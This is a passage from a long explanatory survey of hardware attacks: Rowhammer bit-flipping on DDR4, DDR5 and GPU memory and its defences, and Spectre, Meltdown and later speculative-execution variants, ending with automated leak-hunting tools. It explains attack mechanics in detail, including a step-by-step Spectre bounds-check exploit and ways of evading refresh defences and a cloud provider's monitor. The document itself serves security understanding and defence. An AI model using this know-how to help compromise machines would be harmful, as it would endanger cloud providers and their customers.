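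Lucian Cojocar, later a co-author of Intel's article, and colleagues at VU Amsterdam solved this problem with ECCploit, an attack they announced in 2018. Correcting an error takes measurably longer than an ordinary read, so an attacker can find weak bits one at a time, while the memory corrects each flip, and then arrange the data so that three flip together. This took between about half an hour and a week on DDR3 servers. In 2025 another group's ECC.fail extended such attacks to DDR4 servers, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025).

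### Guessing which rows need protection

Kim's group had proposed a simple defence in 2014. Whenever the controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability, such as 1 in 1,000, so each neighbour has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being refreshed. The probability that a neighbour gets no refresh during 139,000 activations is (1 − 1/2000)¹³⁹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10³⁰. But if a chip fails after 10,000 activations, the probability is about 1 in 150, and an attacker can try repeatedly. To protect such a chip, the controller has to refresh neighbours much more often, which slows the memory.

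DDR4 manufacturers instead relied mainly on target row refresh (TRR). A chip with TRR tries to identify the rows a program is hammering and refreshes their neighbours during the regular refresh commands. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), a bank typically has tens of thousands of rows, but TRR typically tracks only 4 to 28 of them or picks some at random.

In 2020 researchers in Amsterdam and Zurich defeated TRR by hammering more rows than it could track. Their program, TRRespass, flipped bits on 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. A year later Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 modules it tested. It hammered some rows more often than others and searched automatically for patterns that TRR did not stop. In Half-Double, also from 2021, Google researchers flipped bits two rows away from the row they hammered. TRR's extra refreshes of the row in between helped cause these flips, because refreshing a row also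 activates it.

Intel built a similar defence into some of its memory controllers, but a controller can't always identify which rows are neighbours. Chip designers may number rows out of physical order, and manufacturers replace defective rows with spares elsewhere on the chip. As Cojocar and Leong explain, the controller may then refresh the wrong row.

### Phoenix and the gaps in DDR5

DDR5 refreshes twice as often as DDR4 and has error correction inside each chip. Its manufacturers also improved TRR but kept the details secret. According to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, many people believed DDR5 had effectively solved the Rowhammer problem. When researchers at ETH Zurich tried Blacksmith's approach on ten DDR5 modules in 2024, they flipped bits on only one.

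The memory cells themselves were no stronger. Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, describes switching off refresh on two DDR5 modules, from Samsung and Micron. Bits flipped on both after as few as 16,000 activations of each neighbouring row, or 32,000 in total. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) calculates that an attacker can activate rows in a DDR5 bank up to 620,000 times between refreshes, about 19 times that total. The remaining explanation for the improvement was TRR, because none of the three Intel and AMD processors that Jattke's group tested used refresh management, a new DDR5 feature in which the controller gives the chip extra time to protect its rows.

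The group worked out how TRR behaved on modules from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer. They turned off automatic refresh, chose rows whose data would fade after a known time, and hammered next to a different one of these rows in each interval between refresh commands. If a row kept its data past that time, TRR must have refreshed it, so TRR had registered the hammering in that interval.

On one module, TRR's behaviour repeated every 128 intervals, or about half a millisecond. Earlier attack programs were written for a cycle of 16. In the second half of the cycle, TRR mostly sampled the last of every four intervals and almost never the first two. When it did sample one of those two, it usually registered only the final activation. The researchers therefore hammered their target during the first two intervals of each four, ended each of those two with a decoy access, and hammered decoy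 rows the rest of the time. Another module had a cycle of 2,608 intervals with similar gaps.

To use the gaps, a program has to stay synchronized with thousands of refresh commands, which it can detect because they briefly delay its reads. If it misses one, it starts hammering in the intervals that TRR samples. With the best existing synchronization method, an attacker would have needed about 592,000 attempts to succeed once. The new attack, Phoenix, recovers from missed commands by skipping ahead to the right place in the pattern when too much time has passed since the last detected refresh.

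In September 2025, *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) reported bit flips on all 15 SK Hynix desktop modules tested. The researchers gained administrator rights on a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds by corrupting a page table. Simulations showed that the flips on 11 of the modules could also corrupt an RSA key belonging to another virtual machine. The chips' built-in error correction did not prevent the attack because it corrects data as it is read but leaves the wrong bit in memory, where a second flip in the same block can make the error visible.

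The researchers did not test Phoenix on other manufacturers' modules, so those may have better TRR. But Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* concludes that current defences are too predictable, because an analyst who understands how TRR works can design a pattern to avoid it. A sounder design would meet the standard applied in *From Fleet to Lab* and remain secure even if attackers knew everything about it except its random numbers.

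Nobody can update the TRR in chips already in use. Arghire reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by 8.4%. AMD chose a different refresh mode and made it the default in new firmware for its desktop processors. Antipov (2026) notes in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that this mode can make manually tuned memory unstable, and that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident. Most home users probably have more to fear from ordinary malware. The danger is greater for cloud companies, whose customers run their own programs on shared machines.

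Other researchers have found new ways to hammer memory. Attacks had become less effective on recent Intel processors, but *ρHammer* (2025) revived them on the four latest designs by using prefetch instructions instead of ordinary reads. *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes flipping bits from a device plugged into a Thunderbolt port, without running any program on the computer's processor.

### Graphics cards

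Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own DRAM. In July 2025 a team at the University of Toronto announced GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia cards. It flipped bits in the memory of an RTX A6000. A single flip in a neural network's stored numbers could reduce its accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. Nvidia advised customers to switch on ECC, which had stopped the attack.

Three attacks published in April 2026 went much further. In GPUBreach, a program corrupts the GPU's own page tables, which gives it access to all the card's memory. It then exploits bugs in Nvidia's driver to take over the whole computer, one of the attack's discoverers told The Hacker News (2026). This works even when the computer is using its IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only when the IOMMU is off, which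 is the default according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, GDDRHammer does not lead to administrator rights, but Andrew Kwong, one of its discoverers, said it gives an attacker access to all of the processor's memory. His team may not have obtained those rights, but an attacker who can write anywhere in main memory can take over the machine.

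In August 2026 the Toronto team also defeated ECC with GPUThor. Like Blacksmith, it activates the rows next to the victim much more often than the decoys. A GPU merges repeated reads from threads that run in lockstep into one activation, so the team spread the reads over separate groups of threads. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 377,552 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A5000, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). GPUHammer had produced 16 on an RTX A6000, and GDDRHammer 758.

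With ECC on, the team hammered one bank of an A6000 for a day. They caused one silent error, in which ECC miscorrected three flipped bits, and 11 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. Each of the 11 stopped every program on the card until somebody reset it. An operator is likely to notice repeated crashes, so ECC still makes a stealthy attack difficult. But an attacker who only wants to disable a shared card can do so every couple of hours. The researchers advise against sharing cards between customers.

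### Counting every activation

The most principled fix so far is per-row activation counting (PRAC), which the memory industry's standards body, JEDEC, added to DDR5 in 2024. The chip keeps a counter for each row and increments it at every activation. When a count reaches a threshold, the chip signals the memory controller to pause normal traffic, then refreshes the neighbouring rows. An attacker can't evade PRAC by overflowing a short list of tracked rows or by activating rows between samples, because the chip counts every activation. Marazzi and colleagues consider a fix of this kind mandatory for future chips.

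PRAC's security depends on choosing the right threshold. Several neighbours can disturb the same victim row while each stays below the threshold. *PVAC* (2026) explains that designers must therefore set the threshold well below the number of activations a victim can tolerate, and proposes counting the disturbance each victim receives instead. An attacker can also bring many rows close to the threshold together. The chip can refresh only a few rows' neighbours during each pause, while the attacker keeps hammering the remaining rows. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) analyses the worst such pattern to find the highest count an attacker can reach.

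Counting activations also doesn't measure how long a row stays open. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich showed that keeping a row open longer, which they called RowPress, greatly reduces the number of activations needed to flip a bit. Controllers can limit the effect by closing rows promptly.

PRAC slows memory even when nobody is attacking, because updating the counter makes each activation take longer. The slowdown grows as chips become more vulnerable, since lower thresholds cause more pauses. The pauses can also leak information through a side channel. In 2025 Jeonghyun Woo and colleagues timed the pauses to infer which rows another program had been reading, and recovered part of an AES key from code that used lookup tables.

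None of this reopens the gaps that Phoenix used, and designers can deal with most of it by setting cautious thresholds and accepting slower memory. Deployment is the more immediate problem. Google wrote in September 2025 that current DDR5 systems did not support PRAC, and expected it in later DDR5 products and in LPDDR6, the next generation of memory for phones and laptops. In July 2026 Cojocar and Leong noted that PRAC was still an optional part of DDR5, as was the test mode for checking its counters. PRAC also requires a compatible memory controller, so new memory modules alone can't protect an older computer. Cojocar and Leong expect more attacks, and think Rowhammer is "unlikely to be solved completely".

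## Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2026

Unlike Rowhammer, which relies on a memory chip returning the wrong data, Spectre and Meltdown work on processors that give the right answer. Processor designers had assumed that a chip was correct if its final results matched its specification, regardless of its intermediate steps. A chip could therefore run instructions that it shouldn't, as long as it cancelled their results before any program could use them. Affected chips do cancel the results, but the instructions leave traces in the cache that a program can find by timing its own reads.

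### Running ahead

Programs contain many branches, points where the next instruction depends on some condition. If the condition depends on data that isn't in the cache, checking it means waiting for main memory. To avoid the wait, the processor uses a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses the outcome from those of earlier branches. The processor saves a copy of its registers and continues along the guessed path, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was right, it keeps the results and has saved time. Otherwise, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path, having lost little more time than it would have by waiting.

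Processors also run instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs are ready and making the results final in the original sequence. An instruction is called transient if it runs but the processor throws away its results. The 2023 survey *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* calls the whole attack class "transient execution".

To learn anything from transient instructions, an attacker needs a precise way to check what is in the cache. Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published one, Flush+Reload, in 2014. It uses memory that the attacker shares with the victim, such as a system library that the operating system loads once for all programs. The attacker removes one 64-byte line of that memory from the cache, waits, then reads the line and times the read. A fast read means another program used the line in the meantime. The attack works even if the attacker and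 victim run on different processor cores, as long as the cores share a cache.

### The bounds check, line by line

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, explain the simplest form of the attack with two lines of code, of a kind that might occur in an operating system or an encryption library:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The attacker supplies the number x. The first line is a bounds check, which makes sure x refers to an item in the list array1. The second line reads that item, multiplies it by 256, and reads the resulting position in another list, array2. The code has no bug, and if the processor ran the lines strictly in order, the program would never read past the end of array1.

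Suppose array1 has 16 one-byte items and starts at address 1,000, and the victim keeps a secret byte, 75, at address 5,000. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of x, from 0 to 15. The branch predictor now predicts that the check will succeed.
2. He removes array1_size and array2 from the cache. The secret has to stay in the cache, where it will be if the victim has used it recently.
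3. He calls the code with x = 4,000. To carry out the first line, the processor needs array1_size, which has to come from main memory. It predicts that the check will succeed and goes on to the second line.
4. Item 4,000 of array1 would be at address 5,000, so the processor reads the secret, 75. It multiplies 75 by 256 and reads position 19,200 of array2, which brings that line into the cache.
5. The value of array1_size arrives. Since 4,000 is not less than 16, the processor restores its registers, and y never receives a value. But the line from array2 is still in the cache.
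6. The attacker reads positions 0, 256, 512 and so on of array2 and times each read. Only position 75 × 256 is fast, so the secret is 75.

The multiplication puts each possible value on its own cache line. Without it, 75 and its neighbours would share a line and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

An attacker who can't read array2 directly can call the code again with a valid x and time the call, which tends to be faster if the item at x equals the secret.

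On a Surface Pro 3 laptop, an unoptimised version of this attack read about 10 kilobytes per second, fast enough to read a 256-byte secret in about a fortieth of a second. The attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the read, because the processor could run that far ahead.

The researchers also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, which read private memory from the Chrome process that ran it. JavaScript has no instruction for emptying the cache, so they pushed data out of it by reading about 2,000 other addresses. Chrome had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so they started a second thread that only counted and used its count as a clock.

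A second variant, usually called Spectre v2, uses indirect branches, which are jumps to an address that the program works out as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps, but the predictors in the Intel chips tested did not separate one program's jumps from another's. An attacker could therefore jump repeatedly to an address in his own program, and the processor would then speculatively jump to the same address in the victim's program. He only needed an address where the victim already had a few instructions that would leak information. For their Windows demonstration, Kocher and colleagues found two suitable instructions in a standard system library.

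### The forbidden read in Meltdown

Spectre makes the victim's code leak data that it is allowed to read, while Meltdown lets the attacker's own program read data without permission.

In 2017, operating systems normally kept the kernel, their most privileged part, in every program's address space and marked it as off limits to the program. This made switching between the program and the kernel fast. The kernel's section of the address space usually included a map of all or most of the computer's physical memory. When a program tried to read a forbidden address, vulnerable processors fetched the data and checked the permission at the same time. They raised a fault only when the read was due to become final, and in the short time before that, the next instructions could already use the data.

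In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues read a forbidden byte, multiplied it by 4,096, and read that position in a list of their own. The processor then raised a fault and discarded the results, but the line from the list stayed in the cache, where they could find it with Flush+Reload. They multiplied by 4,096 to put each possible value on a separate page, because the prefetcher doesn't load data across page boundaries. A fault normally ends the program, so they either let a copy of the program crash while the original checked the cache, or used an Intel feature that cancels a group of instructions without raising a fault.

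The paper reports overall speeds of 3.2 to 503 kilobytes per second, though its most detailed tests reached 582 on a Core i7-8700K. The high speeds require the secret to be in the processor's fastest cache already. From main memory, the attack at first read less than 10 bytes per second on most machines, because the processor usually raised the fault before the data arrived. The researchers increased this to 3.2 kilobytes per second by getting the processor to load the data into the cache beforehand.

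Meltdown worked on a range of Intel processors, on rented cloud machines and on a Samsung phone chip. It also worked between containers, which separate a cloud provider's customers but run them all on the same kernel. It did not work on the AMD processors tested. These also ran instructions past an illegal read, but the attack probably failed because they checked permission before passing the data on. Spectre affected Intel, AMD and Arm designs because it relies on prediction rather than on a late permission check.

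### Why several teams found it at once

In May 1995 Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell published *The Intel 80x86 Processor Architecture: Pitfalls for Secure Systems*. They argued that reviewers scrutinised software far more than the hardware that was supposed to protect it, and warned that programs could use the processor's cache as a covert channel. Spectre and Meltdown both use this channel to get the data out. The paper didn't predict Spectre, and Intel's first processor with out-of-order speculative execution, the Pentium Pro, went on sale six months later. If NSA's denial is true, nobody is known to have combined speculative execution with the cache channel for another 22 years.

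Several people then discovered Spectre and Meltdown within months of one another. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported his findings to the manufacturers in June 2017. Paul Kocher, who had discovered timing attacks in 1995, found Spectre independently. A group at Graz University of Technology found Meltdown, and so did Thomas Prescher and Werner Haas of the German company Cyberus Technology. Project Zero acknowledged that the others had reported the flaws before publication. According to Cyberus, Intel lifted the embargo on disclosure on 3 January 2018.

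*Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018) attributes the coincidence to the state of published research. Anders Fogh, a security consultant who studied processors in his spare time, compares the field to map-making. Everyone starts from the same published map, so everyone sees the same gaps. Papers from around 2005 had shown how to spy through the cache, and Flush+Reload made the technique precise. In 2013 Ralf Hund, Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz noticed that when a program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before denying access. The time this takes reveals where the kernel is, which operating systems try to hide by placing it at a random address. Two papers in 2016 showed that the processor did even more unnecessary work, and a third showed that branch prediction leaked addresses too. Fogh writes that Meltdown was "surrounded on all sides" by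 the end of that year.

Fogh and Daniel Gruss of the Graz group had repeatedly found they were working on the same attacks, including one that used prefetch instructions to locate the kernel. Early in 2017 Fogh began trying to use speculative execution to read kernel memory, though he didn't believe it would work. In July he published a blog post reporting that he had failed. Horn had already reported his own discovery by then and had not seen Fogh's work.

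The teams were not entirely separate, however. Fogh had pitched the idea to Gruss and Michael Schwarz in Graz in March 2017. The two were sceptical and busy, and all three agreed to finish other work first, but the Graz group had heard of the possibility before it found Meltdown. Horn and Kocher are the clearest case of independent discovery.

The embargo also made the coincidence more visible, because if Horn had published in June 2017, the other teams would have read about the flaws instead of finding them. Still, it is striking that others found them within seven months when nobody is known to have found them in the previous two decades or so.

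Fogh's map explains why the discoveries came at about the same time, but only partly why they came so late. A better explanation for the delay is that no group had all the necessary knowledge. Chip designers knew that some processors checked permissions late, but this looked harmless because the forbidden value would never become official. Researchers who knew how much a cache could reveal had to work out the internals of processors from the outside, since manufacturers publish little about them. According to Fogh, most people who came near the gap didn't believe there was anything to find there.

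### Repairs and their costs

A defence against Meltdown existed before the attack was public. In 2017 the Graz group proposed KAISER, which removes almost all of the kernel from each program's address space. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that KAISER was originally meant to stop programs from discovering the kernel's location. It also stops Meltdown, because the forbidden addresses are no longer mapped to memory. Linux adopted it as kernel page-table isolation, and Windows and macOS added their own versions. A few kilobytes of kernel memory must stay mapped. They hold no passwords or keys, but Lipp and colleagues warned that they might reveal where the rest of the kernel is.

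The fix slows programs down because the processor has to switch page tables every time a program calls the kernel. The effect is small for programs that mostly calculate and larger for those that constantly read files or use the network. In February 2018 Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, expected the company's cloud servers to lose between 0.1% and 6% of their performance before tuning.

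Intel then changed its hardware to block Meltdown without this slowdown. But *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) reported a leak from a different part of the processor, the store buffer, which briefly holds data on its way to memory. A program could use this leak to reconstruct what the kernel had just written. Fallout is related to Meltdown, since both give a program data it is not allowed to read. But Intel's hardware fix for Meltdown did not stop Fallout, and the newer processors with the fix were more vulnerable to it than older ones.

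Spectre was harder to repair because manufacturers could not give up prediction. For the bounds-check variant, programmers can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check, or compute a mask that forces x to a safe value even during speculation. Either works, but somebody has to find every vulnerable piece of code, and waiting at every branch would lose most of the benefit of speculation. Browser makers eventually put different websites into separate processes to keep other sites' secrets out of a malicious page's reach.

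Google engineers devised the best-known repair for Spectre v2, the retpoline. It replaces each indirect jump with a return, the instruction that normally takes a program back to where it was before a call. Processors predict returns from a short list of recent calls. The retpoline first makes a call, which puts the address of a harmless loop at the top of this list, then overwrites the real return address in memory with the intended destination. When the return runs, the processor speculatively executes the loop until it has read the real destination from memory, then jumps there. The program loses time to a wrong prediction at every such jump.

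Researchers have since bypassed this repair and later ones. Trujillo and Yan trace the sequence in *TONTOU*. In 2022 Retbleed showed that the list of calls on Intel chips could run empty, after which the processor fell back on predictions that an attacker could influence. On AMD chips, Retbleed misdirected the returns in another way. AMD changed how the kernel performs returns, but in 2023 Inception defeated this change by making the processor predict a call where there was none, which added the attacker's address to the list. AMD responded with saferet, which makes a real call just before each return so that a safe address is on top of the list.

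Newer Intel and AMD processors are designed to keep the kernel's jump predictions separate from those of ordinary programs. But they also use a record of recent jumps to choose between predictions, and in 2022 Branch History Injection manipulated that record on Intel chips. Intel then added ways to clear or isolate the record. In 2025 Training Solo trained the predictor entirely with jumps inside the kernel, and Branch Privilege Injection exploited a delay in how Intel processors update their predictions. All three attacks are variants of Spectre v2, and each sends a victim's jump to the wrong place by corrupting the prediction in a different way.

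### After the predictor has been cleaned

Most of these repairs clean or isolate the predictor slightly before the processor uses it. In 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT targeted the interval between the two steps. With saferet, this interval is only two instructions long, normally some tens of nanoseconds, and the attacker's program can't run anything in the kernel during that time. But any program can set a timer, and when it goes off, the processor stops whatever the kernel is doing to run a short routine called an interrupt handler.

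Trujillo and Yan removed the two instructions from the cache, so the processor took longer to reach the second one and the timer was more likely to go off between them. While the handler ran, they used Inception to put an address of their choice on the list of calls. The kernel then resumed at a point past the cleaning step and used the corrupted list.

*New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (Gordon, 2026) reports that researchers tried this attack on an AMD Zen 2 machine running a current version of Linux. They found the kernel's hidden location in all ten attempts, in about nine minutes each. They could then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts they located the file that holds the administrator's hashed password, which took 18 minutes. On Intel processors they caused wrong predictions in the kernel but did not build a complete attack.

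AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to the way Linux implements saferet, and AMD told the researchers that it planned a kernel patch. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) describes the behaviour as related to Branch History Injection and other known cases, and offers no new guidance. The comparison is reasonable, because the wrong prediction and the cache trace are the same as in Spectre v2. But timing an interrupt to undo a repair is new, and Intel's existing guidance doesn't mention interrupts.

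One remedy is to clean the predictor again when the interrupt ends, which looks workable on AMD. On Intel it could make the attack more reliable, because the attacker needs the handler to leave the predictor in the same state every time, and cleaning would ensure that. A dedicated instruction on newer Intel chips seems to help. Blocking interrupts during the interval would probably slow the computer too much.

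### Predictions for code that has gone

*Branch Target Reuse*, published in September 2026 by VUSec, a security group in Amsterdam, describes an attack on just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program is running. Every modern browser contains them, as does the Linux kernel, which compiles small filters that ordinary programs give it.

The attacker has the compiler generate some code and runs it, so the processor records where a jump into it lands. He then gets the compiler to delete that code and put new code at an overlapping address. The processor makes sure it runs the new code, but it may keep the old prediction. If it does, the next jump speculatively lands at the old entry point, which is now in the middle of the new code. The attacker has filled the new code with constants whose bytes, when read from that point, are instructions that leak data.

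On current Intel processors this attack read Linux kernel memory at 8 bytes per second with all enabled defences working. That was slow, so the researchers read only what they needed, following the kernel's records from one program to the next until they reached the one that had just loaded the administrator's password hash. In Firefox they got as far as a proof of concept, with an estimated leak rate of tens of bytes per second. In Oracle's GraalVM they could make the processor skip a safety check, but the compiler's other work erased the predictions too soon.

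VUSec classes this as a Spectre v2 attack, which fits everything after the jump, but the source of the bad prediction is new. The prediction was correct when the processor recorded it and became dangerous only because the code changed. The chip makers said software should deal with the problem, and Linux now clears the predictions on every core when a new filter reuses an old one's memory.

### Old attacks on new chips

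RISC-V is a free set of processor instructions that any company may use in its own designs. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) reports that every commercially available out-of-order RISC-V model, from SiFive and T-Head, was vulnerable to Spectre in tests. Many people had thought that the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to be vulnerable. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), the researchers read arbitrary kernel memory on one T-Head chip at 338 bytes per second.

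These are the known variants on new hardware, but eight years of repairs to other processors had not carried over to RISC-V. Compilers, operating systems and applications mostly lacked defences. The instruction set had no dedicated instruction to stop speculation, so the researchers had to test each chip to find which ordinary instructions would stop it. Linux has accepted several of their patches.

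The 338 bytes per second on that barely protected chip is about 60 times the rate Trujillo and Yan achieved against a fully patched AMD machine. The machines and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that the repairs made Spectre considerably slower even where they failed to stop it. A slower attack can still steal something small. At five bytes per second, an attacker who knows where a 32-byte key is stored can read it in about six seconds.

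### A clock over the network

Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for thousands of customers. To start them quickly, the company puts many customers' programs in the same process, which browser makers had stopped doing because of Spectre. It relied instead on denying attackers a precise clock. The clock didn't advance while a program was computing, and the program couldn't start a second thread to measure time by counting. Cloudflare also monitored programs for signs of Spectre attacks and moved suspicious ones to a separate process. The best earlier attack leaked two bits per minute, which seemed too slow to matter.

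In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reached 12 bits per second, 360 times as fast, with 99.16% accuracy. Two of the researchers work for Cloudflare. The program requests the time from another computer, runs the Spectre code, and requests the time again. Such a clock is far too coarse to show a single cache miss, so the program reads other data in an order that turns one changed cache line into a long series of misses, and repeats this until the total delay is easy to measure over a network. Even a clock more than 1,200 kilometres away had a stable resolution of hundreds of microseconds.

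The monitoring failed too. It relied on an attacker having to start a program many times, because each run could use only 30 seconds of processor time. Schwarzl and colleagues used a Cloudflare feature for long-lived programs to keep one run going for more than 20 hours. The monitor also measured wrong branch predictions relative to another measure of the processor's activity. The program's constant requests for the time raised that other measure, so the program looked normal.

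In the live service, the researchers stole a login token from a second program of their own. At 12 bits per second, stealing a 200-character token would take a little over two minutes. The processor leaks the data through a variant of the original Spectre. The new element was the attacker's ability to measure time, which Cloudflare's defence had assumed he would not have. The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. It has since improved the monitoring, restricted the addresses that speculative code can reach, and used a processor feature that locks each customer's memory with a separate key.

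### AMD's Turin processors

In November 2026 Google told cloud customers about three flaws in Turin, AMD's fifth generation of server processors. The flaws allow transient scheduler attacks, a family that AMD first disclosed in July 2025 after following up a Microsoft study that tested processors for leaks. According to an article that CISO2CISO reposted, these attacks exploit "false completions", in which something prevents a read from finishing as quickly as predicted. The timing of later operations can then reveal other programs' data.

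The mechanism was new in 2025 because these attacks don't require a mistrained branch predictor. Two of the three Turin flaws are the ones AMD disclosed that year, now confirmed on newer hardware. The third, which the Xen hypervisor's developers call TSA-Fill, is a new member of the same family and may let an attacker infer data in the processor's fastest cache.

AMD had said that Turin's design, Zen 5, was not vulnerable to the two older flaws. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AMD has now corrected that statement. Neither AMD nor Google has reported any exploitation, and Google rates the risk as medium. Google has already protected its customers' virtual machines from one another. To protect programs within a single virtual machine, each customer has to install an operating-system update, then stop the machine completely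 and start it again, because an ordinary reboot doesn't turn the protection on. Some of those updates were not yet available on 12 November.

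## Wider security models and automated search for leaks, 2018 to 2026

Most repairs to Spectre and Meltdown addressed leaks that somebody had already demonstrated. Programmers still couldn't look up which other leaks to expect, because the specification they work from, the processor's instruction set, covers only the results of instructions. In 2021 Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed adding a hardware-software contract, which states what a processor may leak for each program.

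### How a contract works

A contract has two parts. One lists what an attacker may learn from each instruction, such as the address it reads. The other describes how the processor may speculate, for instance by taking the wrong side of a branch. Together they determine everything an attacker may learn when a given program runs on a given input. This list is called the contract trace. Take this program:

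```
z = array1[x]
if (y < 16)
    z = array2[y]
```

Suppose array1 starts at address 1,000 and array2 at 2,000, and each item takes one byte. In two runs x is 10, but y is 100 in one run and 200 in the other. In both runs, the first line reads address 1,010 and the check on y fails.

A strict contract might let an attacker learn only the addresses that the program actually reads. Both runs then have the same trace, 1,010, so an attacker should not be able to tell them apart. But a processor that wrongly predicts that the check will succeed will speculatively read address 2,100 in one run and 2,200 in the other. These addresses are on different cache lines, so an attacker can distinguish the runs, which violates the contract.

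A looser contract allows for wrong guesses at branches and adds the second address to each trace. The traces now differ, so the same processor complies. The processor is no safer than before, but programmers know what to guard against.

In general, take any program p, any two inputs d and d′, and any internal state c in which the processor might start. The processor complies if

Contract(p, d) = Contract(p, d′) implies Attack(p, d, c) = Attack(p, d′, c),

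where Attack is whatever the attacker measures. Guarnieri's group proved compliance for small models of processors with a toy instruction set. They could not do this for commercial chips, whose designs are secret and far more complicated.

### Testing real chips with Revizor

Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, showed how to test commercial chips without knowing how they work inside. Their tool, also called Revizor, repeats four steps:

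1. It generates a short random program and many random inputs.
2. It runs the program in an emulator, a software imitation of the processor, which works out the contract trace for each input. It then groups the inputs that have identical traces.
3. It runs the program on the real chip with each input and measures which parts of the cache the program used.
4. If two inputs in the same group consistently leave different marks in the cache, the chip has leaked something that the contract forbids.

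Revizor compares emulator traces only with each other, and chip measurements only with each other, so it doesn't need a model of how the chip produces those measurements.

Two random inputs seldom have the same trace, so Revizor makes matches more likely by limiting programs to four registers and a small area of memory, and by drawing inputs from a narrow range. Earlier runs can also cause a difference in the cache by training the branch predictor differently. To check for this, Revizor swaps the two inputs' places in the sequence and discards the difference if their positions caused it.

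Revizor took just under five minutes on average to find the bounds-check form of Spectre on an Intel Skylake chip, when given a contract that forbade any leak from speculation. The search didn't depend on finding one rare program, because many random programs leak. Revizor also found a new variant, in which the cache reveals how long a division took. A speculative read leaves a trace only if the division is quick enough for the read to happen before the processor cancels it. The researchers then tested the assumption, used in several proposed defences, that speculative writes don't change the cache, and found it was false on Intel's Coffee Lake.

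Finding Spectre was much easier in 2021 than in 2017 because the researchers already knew to watch the cache for signs of speculation. Finding previously unknown leaks is a better test of a search tool. According to Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor*, a version of Revizor up to 100 times faster found two such leaks, affecting string comparison and division, that both manual and automated searches had missed.

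### Leaks between virtual machines

The original Revizor ran all its test programs in the kernel, so it could not test whether data crossed from one virtual machine or program to another. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended it to run random code for an attacker and a victim in turn. The contract allowed the attacker to learn which addresses the victim used, but nothing else about the victim's data.

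The tests ran almost 30 million programs on six Intel and AMD processors over 88 machine-days and took more than 20 billion measurements. The tool found all six known leaks that could occur in these tests and four new ones, with only two false alarms.

The most serious new leak, on AMD's Zen 4, let one virtual machine read another's memory a bit at a time if the data was in the cache. Another let an ordinary program infer the data in roughly the kernel's last 32 writes to memory. These two leaks led AMD to discover the transient scheduler attacks. The other two exposed only harmless settings, and AMD decided not to fix them, though they contradicted its earlier claim that its chips did not have this kind of flaw.

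When the researchers wrote their paper, they still didn't know what caused the leak between virtual machines. This unexplained leak is the best evidence so far that random testing can uncover a new mechanism as well as variants of old ones.

The tool can also check repairs. Linux developers had replaced an early fix for a leak in AMD's division unit after outside reviewers objected to it. The tests confirmed that the early fix failed and that its replacement worked.

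### TREVEX and the floating-point unit

Someone has to write a contract and adapt an emulator before Revizor can test a chip. Daniel Weber and colleagues at CISPA removed both requirements in *TREVEX* (2026). Their tool runs an attacker and a victim on two threads that share a processor core. Both execute the same or similar instructions, so the victim's data ends up in the hidden buffers those instructions use. The tool then looks for an operation that should have only one result but leaves traces of several values in the cache.

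The group tested 20 microarchitectures from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. Each chip took 25 hours and 140 million executions, according to SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026). The main discovery was Floating Point Divider State Sampling, an attack on AMD's first Zen designs, Zen 1 and Zen+, which reads data left over in the unit that divides fractional numbers. The researchers showed that a malicious website could use it to steal data from the operating system. AMD (2026) rated the flaw only 2.0 out of 10 because privileged code rarely uses this unit.

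The attack is new but closely related to the division leak that Linux had already fixed, since both expose data left over from an earlier division. TREVEX also found a new way to make AMD chips briefly pass on a wrong floating-point result. The known trigger was an extremely small input, but multiplying two ordinary small numbers also works if their product is too small to represent. AMD treats this as part of a flaw it catalogued in 2021. That seems right about the mechanism, but SecWest points out that a defence that checks only the inputs would miss the new trigger.

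### Proofs about seL4 and time

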